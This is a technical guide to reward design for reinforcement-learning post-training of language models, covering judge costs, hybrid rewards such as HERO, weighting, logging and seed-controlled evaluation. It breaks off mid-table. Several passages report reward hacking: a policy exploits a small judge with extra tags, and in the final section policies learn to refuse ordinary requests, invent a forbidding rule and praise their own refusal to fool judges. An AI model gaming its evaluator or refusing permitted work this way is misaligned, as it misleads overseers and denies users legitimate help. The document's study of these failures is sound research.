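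The slower written grade wasn't reliably better than the one-token judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. On GSM8K, the one-token judge was slightly more accurate. On AIME, Qwen3-8B ranked the correct solution higher 97.4% of the time with a written grade and 91.0% with one token, but for the newer Qwen3.5-9B the figures were 95.0% and 94.9%. Only the written grader was given a reference solution, so even the gap with Qwen3-8B doesn't show that writing helped.

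### One call for the whole rubric

Without prefix caching, putting every criterion into one call saves reading time, but the judge may then do worse. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the same policies, judges and test sets as in their comparison of verdict formats. Each table cell gives two scores for the policy, the first after training with separate calls and the second after training with a single call. An asterisk marks a difference larger than the sum of the two standard deviations.

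| Policy and training judge | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.140, 0.143 | 0.266, 0.239* | 0.371, 0.332* | 0.302, 0.306 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.158, 0.155 | 0.280, 0.270* | 0.383, 0.362* | 0.334, 0.335 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.260, 0.252 | 0.313, 0.319 | 0.558, 0.547* | 0.516, 0.494* |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.261, 0.256 | 0.321, 0.323 | 0.557, 0.562 | 0.522, 0.521 |

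The single call scored higher in six of 16 comparisons, but separate calls scored higher in all six comparisons with a clear difference. Four of the clear differences were with the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B. In a smaller check with a 7-billion-parameter policy and judge, each method scored higher on two of the four test sets.

The single call made the weaker judge more lenient, especially on criteria in the first half of the rubric. On science questions, it also raised the share of uniform groups from 4.7% to 25.3% for one policy and from 2.6% to 33.8% for the other. With GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was from 4.3% to 7.6%. The time the policy takes to write a uniform group's responses is wasted, so when a third of the groups are uniform, some of the saving on the judge is lost. Separate calls with prefix caching avoid this trade-off. Without caching, a single call is a reasonable choice if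 the judge is strong.

### Larger judges

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K with judges of different sizes. Each judge wrote one sentence and then two scores from 1 to 5. On eight GPUs, a run took 84 minutes with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge and 88 minutes with a 4-billion-parameter one.

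Only the run with the smaller judge used gradient regularization, which penalises large gradients and needs extra passes through the policy. In the same researchers' experiments on another mathematics dataset, regularization raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. If the proportions were similar on GSM8K, regularization added about 1% to the run, and the larger judge would have added about 6% to an otherwise identical run.

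Using the small judge to save those few minutes is risky. Without regularization, the policy trained with it learned to get undeserved rewards by adding extra brackets and tags, and reached only 20.7% accuracy, compared with 41.0% with regularization.

A judge can be faster than its name suggests. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, so it does about as much arithmetic as a small model. However, all 35 billion parameters have to fit in memory.

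### The judge's share of a training step

In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed each stage of training a 14-billion-parameter policy on 32 GPUs. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, scoring took 7% of each step, generating responses 71% and updating the policy 22%. Rule-based checks took 5% of the time on mathematics, and running programs took 13% on coding tasks, so a judge isn't always the slowest scorer.

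Scoring with a rubric can take far more compute. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) judged each criterion separately and also gave an overall grade. When scoring began only after all the responses were complete, each training step took 79.9% longer than with rule-based rewards. If the rule-based checks took almost no time, scoring made up about 44% of the longer step. Scoring in parallel with generation reduced the overhead to 43.5%, and a faster judge reduced it further to 7.7%.

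Parallel scoring works because response lengths vary widely. In Gao and colleagues' runs, three quarters of the responses had at most about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached 16,000. GPUs that finish early normally wait for the longest response, and a judge can score the finished responses during that wait. *RollPacker* does this and adjusts how much GPU capacity scoring gets, which shortened steps by an average of 23.9%. This reduction is larger than scoring's original share of step time because the system had already made generation faster.

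Giving the judge its own GPUs can be slower than sharing. Suppose the policy's work takes time T_p on all the GPUs, the judge's takes T_r, and both scale perfectly with the number of GPUs. If they take turns, a step lasts T_p + T_r. If the judge permanently gets a fraction f of the GPUs and the two run at the same time, the step lasts for the longer of T_p/(1 − f) and T_r/f. The best f makes both equal to T_p + T_r, and any other f makes the step longer. Separate GPUs can therefore save time only by using GPU time that would otherwise be idle.

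*StageBreaker* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning for video models, GPUs reserved for scoring were busy for only 36% of each step and sat idle while the policy was training. This arrangement was 22% slower than sharing the same total number of GPUs.

Memory limits can also rule out a scorer. Shen and colleagues didn't use their reranker in the experiment with a 6.7-billion-parameter policy, because making room for it would have required moving model weights off the GPUs, which would have made training too slow.

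The policy can also start writing responses for the next batch before training on the current one has finished. This reduces idle time, as *RL in the Wild* (2025) explains, but the policy then learns from responses written by an older version of itself. Gao and colleagues warn that this often lowers accuracy.

### When a service returns only text

If a hosted model returns no token probabilities, a soft judge must use sampled verdicts, which take more compute. With ten verdicts per response, each from a separate request, the worked step needs 5,120 calls, as many as the ten-criterion rubric. A hosted model that always reasons before it answers loses the speed advantage of a one-token verdict, even if it returns probabilities. Running an open-weight judge or a reranker avoids both problems but requires GPU memory.

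If a hosted judge charges $0.20 per million tokens read and $1 per million written, the token counts in the table imply a cost of about $100 per 1,000 steps with the one-token judge and $1,360 with the rubric in separate calls. Providers also limit each customer's requests per minute, which can slow training more than the judge itself does.

### Ways to spend less

A rubric depends only on the prompt, so a developer can write it once and reuse it for every response. Fu and colleagues do this for 2,000 prompts, using a language model in five roles that each write three to seven criteria. That takes 12,000 calls before training, one per prompt for a sample response and five for the criteria. With 25 criteria per prompt and groups of eight responses, a single pass over the prompts would take 400,000 judge calls. Writing the rubrics is therefore a small share of the calls, and removing a criterion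 that rarely separates responses saves far more calls than simplifying how the rubrics are written.

Verdicts are harder to reuse because most responses are new. Reuse is easier with a judge that receives only the final line of a response, like the one Su and colleagues built. If five responses in a group end with the same line, one greedily decoded verdict can be used for all five.

Distillation replaces a large judge with a small one trained to reproduce its judgments. Su and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter judge, for example, needs about a tenth of the arithmetic of the 72-billion-parameter model that produced its 160,000 training labels. At 512 responses per step, the smaller judge would take about 350 steps to save as much computation as those labels required, not counting fine-tuning. A distilled judge therefore makes most sense for long runs, or when several runs can share it.

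A check that takes little compute can score some responses without a judge call. The rule-based mathematics checkers that Huang and colleagues tested were almost always right when they accepted an answer but rejected 14% of correct ones, so it makes sense to send only the rejected answers to a judge. If half the responses are correct, this saves about 43% of the judge calls. LinkedIn's rule against copied text instead fails some queries without a judge call.

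A rejection rule is safe only if it almost never rejects a good response. For the moons question, rejecting every response that contains a number other than zero would catch the altered copy without a judge, but it would also reject the good response "Neither of the 2 planets has a moon." Sending a small random sample of the rejected responses to the judge would reveal such mistakes with little extra compute.

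## Combining signals in a hybrid reward

A hybrid reward combines two or more scores for the same response. This differs from screening responses with a quick check before calling a judge, which saves compute but still takes each response's reward from only one scorer. Usually one score is a hard signal, such as a pass-fail verdict h of 1 or 0, and the other is a soft signal, such as a reranker's score s between 0 and 1. The verdict leaves many responses tied, and the soft score can be high for a wrong answer, so each could make up for the other's weakness, depending on the formula that combines them.

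### Four designs

| Design | Reward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w·h + (1 − w)·s | A high soft score can outweigh a failed check |
| Gate | h·(1 − α + α·s) | A group in which every response fails still teaches nothing |
| Bands | s rescaled to between 1 − β and 1 + β for passes, and between −α and α for fails | When all responses pass or all fail, the soft score alone decides the advantages |
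| Floor or veto | A fixed low value if the response breaks a rule, otherwise s | A rule that wrongly rejects a response overrides its soft score |

The next table applies these designs to the question about moons, with the advantages in brackets. The hard signal is the verdict of a judge that has the reference answer. This judge passes only the near-copy and the paraphrase. The soft signal is the invented reranker score from earlier, which is 0.98 for the near-copy, 0.80 for the paraphrase, 0.97 for the altered copy and 0.60 for the partial answer. The veto does not use the verdict and gives 0 to any response that contains a number other than zero.

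| Design | Near-copy | Paraphrase | Altered copy | Partial answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.1 | 0.98 (+1.09) | 0.82 (+0.10) | 0.87 (+0.42) | 0.54 (−1.62) |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | 0.99 (+1.12) | 0.90 (+0.81) | 0.49 (−0.64) | 0.30 (−1.29) |
| Gate, α = 0.3 | 0.99 (+1.06) | 0.94 (+0.94) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.00) |
| Bands, α = β = 0.1 | 1.10 (+1.18) | 0.90 (+0.78) | 0.10 (−0.78) | −0.10 (−1.18) |
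| Veto | 0.98 (+1.04) | 0.80 (+0.56) | 0 (−1.61) | 0.60 (+0.01) |

With a weight w of 0.1 on the verdict, the weighted sum ranks the false altered copy above the correct paraphrase. This happens whenever (1 − w)(0.97 − 0.80) is greater than w, which is true for any w below about 0.15. If soft scores always lie between 0 and 1, a w above 0.5 keeps every pass above every fail. That guarantee doesn't hold if the developer uses the reranker's logits. The gap between the altered copy and the paraphrase is then 2.09, and the false answer ranks higher for any w below 0.68.

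The gate and the bands rank passes above fails, as long as the bands don't overlap. But the bands rank the partial answer below the altered copy, because the reranker does. Only the veto produces the ranking a careful reader would choose, but it works only for faults that a rule can describe.

A cap is a milder veto that limits the soft score instead of replacing it. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentTune, a software library that can cap a judge's score at 0.2 when a response shares no vocabulary with the retrieved text. The cap prevents high rewards for some invented answers, but it relies on shared words. If the retrieved text used the same words as the reference answer about the moons, the cap would cut the paraphrase's reward to 0.2 and its advantage to −1.52, while the altered copy would get an advantage of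 +0.88.

A floor should lie below the lowest reward that any acceptable response can get. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) applies this when training a judge, giving −8 for an unparseable verdict and between −6 and 4 for a parseable one. LinkedIn's rule against copied six-word sequences was also a floor, and the run that used it scored 0.147 higher with the held-out judge.

### HERO: soft scores within pass and fail bands

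In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) combined a mathematics checker with a reward model in a method called HERO. They first tested both kinds of scorer on 750 responses to problems with hard-to-check answers. The best rule-based checker accepted 68.4% of correct answers and no wrong ones. At a low threshold, the reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 91.7% of correct answers but also 46.4% of wrong ones. At the highest threshold they tried, it accepted 62.4% of correct answers and 18.1% of wrong ones, which was worse than the checker on both measures.

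HERO splits each response group by the checker's result and rescales the reward model's scores separately within each part:

fail: r = −α + 2α·m
pass: r = (1 − β) + 2β·m
m = (s − min s) / (max s − min s + ε)

The minimum and maximum cover only the responses with the same check result, and ε prevents division by zero. Tao and colleagues set α and β to 0.05 for checkable training problems and 0.1 for the rest.

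This rescaling always stretches the scores to the full width of the band. If two passing responses score 0.98 and 0.97, one gets the top of the band and the other the bottom, just as they would with scores of 0.98 and 0.10.

HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely, since these should have more to teach. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores for a prompt and σ̄ its running average over training, every reward for that prompt is multiplied by

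w(σ) = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + e^(−k(σ − σ̄))).

With the settings in the main text (w_min = 0.5, w_max = 2 and k = 5), a prompt with average variation gets a weight of 1.25. The appendix lists different settings (w_min = 0.4, w_max = 3 and k = 6).

The paper's formula multiplies the reward by the weight, which should have almost no effect under standard GRPO because GRPO cancels any factor that all responses to a prompt share. The paper calls the step "advantage reweighting", and the weights would have an effect if the program applied them to the advantages instead.

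### HERO's results

Tao and colleagues trained two policies, Qwen3-4B and OctoThinker-8B, on three sets of 2,000 mathematics problems. One set had easily checked answers, one had hard-to-check answers and one was an even mixture. Each cell in the table gives the average accuracy on four checkable benchmarks, then on two hard-to-check ones that a GPT model graded.

| Policy and training problems | Reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
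|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, checkable | 56.4, 54.6 | 58.3, 57.1 | 62.0, 66.3 |
| Qwen, hard to check | 55.1, 53.7 | 47.4, 54.2 | 56.8, 56.5 |
| Qwen, mixed | 55.1, 54.0 | 56.1, 58.9 | 58.8, 64.1 |
| OctoThinker, checkable | 38.1, 28.7 | 37.6, 30.3 | 40.1, 32.6 |
| OctoThinker, hard to check | 35.4, 30.9 | 34.6, 27.8 | 41.0, 34.6 |
| OctoThinker, mixed | 35.6, 30.1 | 35.4, 28.2 | 40.2, 33.2 |

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen scored 48.2 and 47.1, and OctoThinker scored 33.3 and 27.0. HERO had the best average in all 12 comparisons, beating the better of the other two rewards by 1.7 to 9.2 points. The checker alone did worst when the training problems were hard to check, and training on them lowered Qwen's score on the checkable tests. The checker probably failed every response in many groups, so the policy learned nothing from those groups.

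Two details make the size of the gains less certain. Tao and colleagues counted problems as hard to check if generated answers had failed the checker, but some of those answers may have been wrong. For Qwen, the reward model's results on all four checkable benchmarks are identical for hard-to-check and mixed training problems, probably because of a copying error.

HERO's lead also shrinks when it is compared with a pass-fail judge. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, the Qwen policy scored 58.1 and 62.5 after training on checkable problems, 55.6 and 54.5 after training on hard-to-check ones, and 58.0 and 63.3 after training on the mixture. HERO led by almost 4 points on both kinds of test after training on checkable problems, but by only 0.8 points after training on the mixture. Much of its advantage over the rule-based checker on mixed data could therefore come from recognising correct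 answers that the checker missed.

### Why the plain sum did worse

Tao and colleagues also tried an ordinary weighted sum of the two signals. The table shows results for the Qwen policy trained on checkable problems. The last column covers HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard-to-check benchmarks.

| Reward | Checkable tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Weighted sum, 0.1 on the checker | 57.6 | 60.2 |
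| Weighted sum, 0.5 on the checker | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Weighted sum, 0.9 on the checker | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Checker only | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

They attribute the poor results to instability caused by the reward model's errors, which blur the difference between correct and wrong answers. However, the final scores show no collapse. The best weighted sum scored within half a point of the checker alone, so adding the reward model gave almost no improvement.

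The scale of the scores may explain why a weight of 0.9 on the checker didn't help. AceMath's scores have no upper limit. If they were added to the checker's score unscaled, a wrong response that outscored a correct one by more than 9 points would get the higher reward even with that weight.

When the model was trained on hard-to-check problems with the reward model alone, the average reward score rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and close to zero at step 150. When training used checkable problems instead, MATH-500 accuracy settled at around 80%. The main table shows no such collapse for the reward model, so its results presumably come from earlier checkpoints.

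### Where the bands help

Varying the reward among failed responses mattered more than varying it among passes. When HERO varied rewards only among the fails, the policy scored 61.4 on checkable tests and 68.4 on hard-to-check ones. The comparison scores of 59.4 and 62.2 appear to come from varying rewards only among the passes. This fits the checker's tendency to reject correct answers, since the reward model can move those answers to the top of the fail band. It often ranks responses well enough to do so. In groups with both passes and fails, the median probability that it scored a random pass above a random fail was 92%, although in about one group in seven it did little better than chance.

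Bands can only partly correct a false fail. If the checker accepted only responses containing the word "zero", the near-copy about the moons would be the only pass, and the paraphrase would get a negative advantage no matter where the soft scorer placed it in the fail band.

Narrow bands (α = 0.05) worked best on checkable problems, and wider bands (0.1 or 0.2) worked best on the mixture. But the width matters only in groups with both passing and failing responses. If all responses fail, the rewards lie between −α and α, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels α. The reward model alone then determines the advantages, and narrowing the band doesn't shrink them. The reward model also determines the advantages in a gate when every response passes.

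*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* avoids this problem by subtracting the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation. In 78% of its groups, every sampled verdict favoured the same side, so the rewards differed only through small differences in calibration. In a banded reward, skipping the division would keep the soft score's influence small in uniform groups.

Prompt weighting raised the score on checkable problems from 60.8 to 62.0 and the score on HardVerify-Math from 69.4 to 73.2. HardVerify-Math has only 250 problems, so a score near 70% has a standard error of almost 3 points and the second gain could be due to chance. Using a reward model with 72 billion parameters instead of 7 billion gave scores of 62.8 and 71.4, so a larger one isn't clearly worth the extra compute.

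### Paying for evidence only when the answer is correct

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) used a gate to train search agents, models that answer difficult questions by searching the web over many steps. Rewarding only the correct answer lets an agent guess from one or two clues and ignore the rest of the question. After training with only that reward, a 30-billion-parameter agent cited 3.5 pages per answer, down from 3.8, and supported fewer of the question's conditions.

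The researchers therefore had a language model split each question into single facts, which serve as a rubric. A fact counts only if the response meets three conditions:

1. It names the people, places or things involved.
2. The pages it cites support the fact.
3. A chain of other supported facts connects the fact to the final answer.

The last condition stops an agent from collecting true but unrelated facts. If R_o is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and R_r is the share of facts that count, the reward is

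R = (1 − α)·R_o + α·R_o·(R_r / max R_r),

where the maximum is over the response group. The table shows a 4-billion-parameter agent's average accuracy on four search benchmarks, with twice the context length used in training.

| Reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.3 |
| Correct answer only (α = 0) | 28.7 |
| Gate, α = 0.1 | 30.8 |
| Gate, α = 0.3 | 36.6 |
| Gate, α = 0.5 | 32.4 |
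| Rubric reward for all responses | 27.1 |

A weight of α = 0.3 did best on every benchmark. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a larger weight distracts the agent from finding the correct answer. They also trained a 30-billion-parameter agent with this weight, and it beat its counterpart trained on correct answers alone by 6.0 points at the same context length.

When wrong answers could also earn the rubric reward, the agent did worse than with no rubric at all. The problem was in groups with no correct answer. With a rubric weight of 0.3, a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one, since a wrong answer gets at most 0.3 and a correct one at least 0.7. But if one of four responses reaches a wrong answer with good evidence and the other three get zero for exceeding the length limit, the rewards are 0.3, 0, 0 and 0. The wrong answer then gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a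 lone correct answer would get. Zhang and colleagues report that such groups were common early in training.

This seems to contradict HERO, where grading the failed responses helped most. The results probably differ because HERO's checker rejected many correct answers, so its fails included good responses that the reward model could identify. The search questions have short answers that a judge can compare with the key, so most failed responses are wrong. The case against partial credit is also less clear than the ablation suggests, because an existing method that rewards wrong answers for finding the right intermediate names beat training on correct answers alone in three of four averages across agent sizes and context lengths.

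### Joining two imperfect scorers

Some tasks have no check reliable enough to act as a gate. To keep the query rewriter in *QReason* from overfitting to the one reranker that supplies its ranking reward, a judge also compares each rewritten query with every passage known to be relevant and answers yes or no. The reward for a rewrite q′ is

r = nDCG@10(q′) + λ · (share of relevant passages that the judge matches to q′).

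Both terms lie between 0 and 1. The table shows the average nDCG@10, out of 100, on BRIGHT, a benchmark of search questions that need reasoning.

| Training | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Original queries, no rewriting | 32.75 |
| Fine-tuning only | 33.50 |
| Fine-tuning, then the ranking reward | 33.85 |
| Fine-tuning, then the judge reward | 33.90 |
| Fine-tuning, then both rewards | 35.18 |

Each reward alone added at most 0.4 points to fine-tuning, while the two together added 1.68. The researchers tried values of λ between 0.1 and 1.5, and 0.6 worked best.

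A weighted sum probably suits this task better than it suited HERO because neither signal here is a correctness test that the other could wrongly overrule. A rewrite that exploits a quirk of the reranker earns less reward if the judge can't match it to the relevant passages. However, the ablation doesn't directly show that the judge prevents overfitting, because it used only one reranker. The full method improved results with three rerankers, by 1.05 to 2.43 points. Testing the version without the judge on the same three rerankers would show whether the judge is responsible.

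### A score that hardly varies

A soft signal can't improve the ranking of responses if it gives them all the same score. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, prove this for a hybrid that multiplies a quality score by a measure of usefulness. Their policy writes only the reasoning for a problem, and a second, frozen model turns it into an answer or a program. The reward is

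r = 0.5·V + 0.5·m·(p − p₀),

where V is 1 if the result passes the check, m is a quality score for the reasoning, and p and p₀ are the frozen model's success rates with and without it. Good-looking reasoning that makes no difference to the success rate earns nothing from the second term, and good-looking reasoning that lowers it is penalised more.

Now suppose a judge supplies m and gives every response in a group the same score c. If q is a response's true chance of success and q₀ the chance without any reasoning, the expected reward is

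0.5·q + 0.5·c·(q − q₀) = 0.5(1 + c)·q − 0.5·c·q₀.

For a given prompt, c and q₀ are constants, so the expected reward is q multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. It therefore ranks the responses exactly as the check would on average, and the scaling and shift don't matter because GRPO is invariant to both. A weighted sum is even simpler, because a constant soft score adds the same amount to every reward.

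The judge in their experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompted with a detailed rubric, came close to this and gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 responses. The table compares this judge with a reward model that Han and colleagues trained on good reasoning and deliberately damaged versions of it. The table's scores are averages over four programming benchmarks.

| Reward | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Check only | 52.28 |
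| Check plus reward model, as a weighted sum | 51.55 |
| Check plus prompted judge × usefulness | 51.54 |
| Check plus reward model × usefulness | 54.89 |

The weighted sum scored slightly lower than the check alone. It gives the less useful of two pieces of reasoning a higher expected reward whenever that piece's lead in quality score exceeds its shortfall in usefulness. The same fault ranked the altered copy above the paraphrase.

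The policy trained with the judge scored slightly lower than the one trained on the check alone. An exactly constant judge score should not have made the policy worse, so either the remaining 27 scores did some harm or the difference is due to chance.

A nearly constant judge score can do harm in a weighted sum. It has almost no influence in a group with both passes and fails. But if all four responses in a group pass and the judge scores them 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, GRPO magnifies the small gap and gives the last response an advantage of −1.73.

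### Choosing weights

A component's influence on training depends on its weight in the formula multiplied by how much the component varies within a group. In the moons example, the verdict has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the reranker's score has one of 0.155, so with equal weights the verdict has more than three times the influence. *Decomposer* (2026) warns that a component with high variance can dominate the advantages whatever its nominal weight.

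*GDPO* (2026) therefore normalises each component within the group before adding them:

A = Σ w_k · (r_k − mean(r_k)) / std(r_k).

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) also describes a further normalisation across the batch, which keeps the updates from growing with the number of components. The method preserves differences that GRPO erases. For example, GRPO gives two responses with total rewards of 0 and 2 the same advantages as two with totals of 0 and 1, even if the better response met two goals in the first case and one in the second.

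Separate normalisation gives a weak signal the same spread as a strong one, which is a drawback for hybrids of a hard and a soft signal. For the moons question, the verdict would need a weight of about 0.35, instead of 0.15, to keep the paraphrase above the altered copy. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that the small constant in the denominator keeps a near-constant component stable. That holds only if the component's spread is about as small as the constant, so a judge whose scores vary by 0.01 would still get full influence.

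*BalCapRL* (2026) gives a different reason for separate normalisation, that a weighted sum treats responses with equal totals alike even when their component scores differ. This is a fault only if the weights don't express the trade-off the developer wants, because otherwise equal totals should earn equal rewards.

It is reasonable to set the weights by starting with the order they must preserve. For a hard check that is nearly always right, a gate or narrow bands guarantee that order without tuning. A weighted sum preserves it if the developer limits the soft score to a fixed range and gives the check more weight than the soft score can offset. The developer can then choose among the remaining weights by comparing three or four training runs on a test that supplies none of the reward, using accuracy as the measure. The best values for the search agents (0.3) and the query rewriter (0.6)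 are not general defaults, since they come from different formulas and their components have different spreads.

### What to log

The total reward does not show which component is changing. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) describes a format reward that reached its maximum early in training and then dominated the total. The total can therefore rise just because the policy has learned the format. Lyngkhoi and colleagues' library stores every component for every response, so a developer can see which component is changing and can later recalculate the advantages with other weights.

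| What to log | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Average of each component | The soft score rises while the pass rate or test accuracy falls, as when HERO's reward model ran alone |
| Standard deviation of each component within groups | A component's spread shrinks towards zero, or one component's spread far exceeds the others' |
| Share of groups in which all responses pass or all fail | The soft score alone is setting the advantages in a growing share of groups |
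| Share of failed responses with a positive advantage | The policy is learning from answers the check rejected |
| Share of pass-fail pairs in which the fail has the higher reward | The soft score is overruling the check |
| How often each veto or cap applies | A sudden rise, or good responses in a random sample of the rejected ones |

The program should also treat a scorer failure differently from a low score. In Lyngkhoi and colleagues' library, a reward function that can't run stops the training with an error instead of returning zero. If it returned zero for every response, that component would no longer affect the advantages, and the failure could go unnoticed because the training curve would still move with the other components.

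## Testing whether a reward design worked

A rising training reward shows only that the policy has learned to raise its score. At LinkedIn, the training judge's scores showed 2.4 times as much improvement as the held-out judge's. Testing a reward requires scoring fixed responses before training, running matched training experiments, grading the policies with evaluators that supplied none of the reward, and comparing those grades with the reward throughout training.

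### Scoring fixed responses before training

The responses should come from the policy being trained, since a scorer can be accurate on other models' answers but inaccurate on this policy's typical mistakes. Fifty prompts with eight responses each give 400 responses, which people label without seeing the scores. The developer then runs the scorer with exactly the set-up used during RL training and measures its agreement with the human labels, how well it ranks the responses to each prompt, and its calibration. The test with paraphrases, changed numbers and copied text should also be run at this stage.

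*On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO* (2026), which trains rerankers on a language model's relevance judgments, reports a check of that judge against human labels. The two agreed on 174 of 188 examples (92.6%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, and most of the judge's errors were false fails. With so few examples, the agreement rate has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, so the check can't distinguish this judge from one that is right 90% of the time.

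For GRPO, ordering within groups matters more. A simple measure is how often the scorer agrees with people on pairs where they prefer one response, counting a tie in its scores as half an agreement. For the question about moons, people would prefer one response in five of the six pairs. In the sixth, the near-copy and the paraphrase are equally good, so any gap between their advantages is an error. The table applies both measures to the scores from earlier examples.

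| Scorer | Pairs in the right order | Near-copy's lead over the paraphrase, in advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Soft judge | 5 of 5 | 0.21 |
| Pass-fail judge | 4.5 of 5 | 0 |
| Reranker, paired with the question | 3 of 5 | 1.16 |
| Embedding similarity | 2 of 5 | 2.42 |

A judge's output format can change whether it is more accurate than another judge. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), the stronger of two judges was 1.4 points more accurate than the weaker one at ranking descriptions but 1.8 points less accurate at scoring them one by one. The stronger judge's scores bunched at 0 and 9, so half of the pairs tied, compared with 2.7% when it ranked them directly.

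To check calibration, the developer sorts the responses into bands by score and compares each band's average score with the share that people passed. GRPO doesn't need calibrated scores, but a reward with a fixed threshold does. Checking each kind of response separately is more useful. If people pass 95% of the paraphrases that score about 0.7 but only 60% of the near-copies with that score, the scorer favours the reference's wording.

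### Matched training runs

Testing a hybrid reward takes at least three training runs, one with each component alone and one with both, plus the untrained policy for comparison. HERO's ablations had this structure. All runs should use the same prompts, group size, length limit and number of updates. They also need equal tuning, because the best of twelve hybrid settings will often beat a single untuned baseline by luck. If the hybrid uses more judge calls, the baseline should get the same amount of computation in another form, such as extra votes.

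When a soft score is meant to separate responses that tie on the verdict, the developer can also shuffle the soft scores among the tied responses and train again as a control. If the policy improves just as much, the content of the soft score didn't cause the improvement.

Each version also needs several random seeds, because the order of the prompts and the sampled responses differ from run to run. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated its fine-tuning with only the seed changed and found that the variance between runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that error bars usually show. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two rewards with three seeds each. Its results varied more between seeds than between rewards, and one measured effect changed sign between seeds.

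The noise depends heavily on the benchmark. For a 4-billion-parameter model in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), the standard deviation across three runs was 5.1 points on the 30-problem AIME, 1.0 on MATH and 0.2 on the average of four benchmarks. Part of this variation comes from the evaluation alone. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine finished models with 20 evaluation seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points.

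If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ the true difference between two rewards, an 80% chance of detecting δ at the usual 5% significance level takes about

n = 15.7 · σ² / δ²

seeds for each reward. With σ at 5 points, that means 16 seeds to detect a difference of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2. With σ at 1 point, four seeds are enough for a difference of 2. Averaging several large benchmarks is therefore a much cheaper way to gain precision than adding runs.

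Using the same seeds for both versions can help further, because some of the noise cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. *The Illusion of Diversity* compared GRPO with a variant on three shared seeds, and the variant led by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. The 95% interval for the average lead is 2.2 ± 0.4 points using these paired differences, and 2.2 ± 1.2 if one treats the runs as unrelated.

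*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows that a single seed can be misleading. It compared plain GRPO with a version that gives rare correct solutions more credit. The table shows the new version's lead on AIME in percentage points, first with one attempt per problem and then with 256 attempts, of which only one has to be right. Each interval is the mean lead plus or minus 4.30 · s/√3, where s is the standard deviation of the three leads.

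| Attempts | Seed 7 | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 | −1.8 to +2.1 |
| 256 | +3.4 | +4.4 | +2.3 | +3.4 | +0.8 to +6.0 |

Seed 42 was the paper's main experiment. On its own, it would have suggested that the method also helps with a single attempt.

### A held-out judge that was fooled

The third step is to grade the trained policies with a held-out judge, human raters and benchmarks that have answer keys. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a study from Meta and Yale, shows why the held-out judge isn't enough on its own. Liu, Yu and colleagues used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold-standard judge. They trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on its 0-to-9 scores for about 164,000 responses. The small judges then supplied the rewards for GRPO, and the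 gold-standard judge graded the resulting policies on 1,000 other prompts. A gap between the two judges' scores showed how far a policy had exploited its training judge.

The study used the judge's expected rating as the reward, so it also tested soft rewards. When judges scored without reasoning first, most policies eventually earned the maximum of 9 from the training judge while their gold-standard scores collapsed. Larger judges only delayed the collapse, and neither a penalty for drifting from the original model nor rubrics written by the gold-standard judge prevented it.

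The researchers trained policies with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, which had learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning. The policies' gold-standard scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, which suggested that these judges had solved the problem. But when the researchers read about 100 outputs from one policy, they found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that forbade them and praise its own refusal. The gold-standard judge kept rewarding this behavior even after the researchers changed its prompt to target it.

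The trick also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, which grades the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. This 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, just above the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It scored 39.1% on the hard prompts, but a policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 86.2% on them using similar tricks.

Agreement with the gold-standard judge before training had not predicted any of this:

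| Training judge | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha × 100) | Gold-standard score during training |
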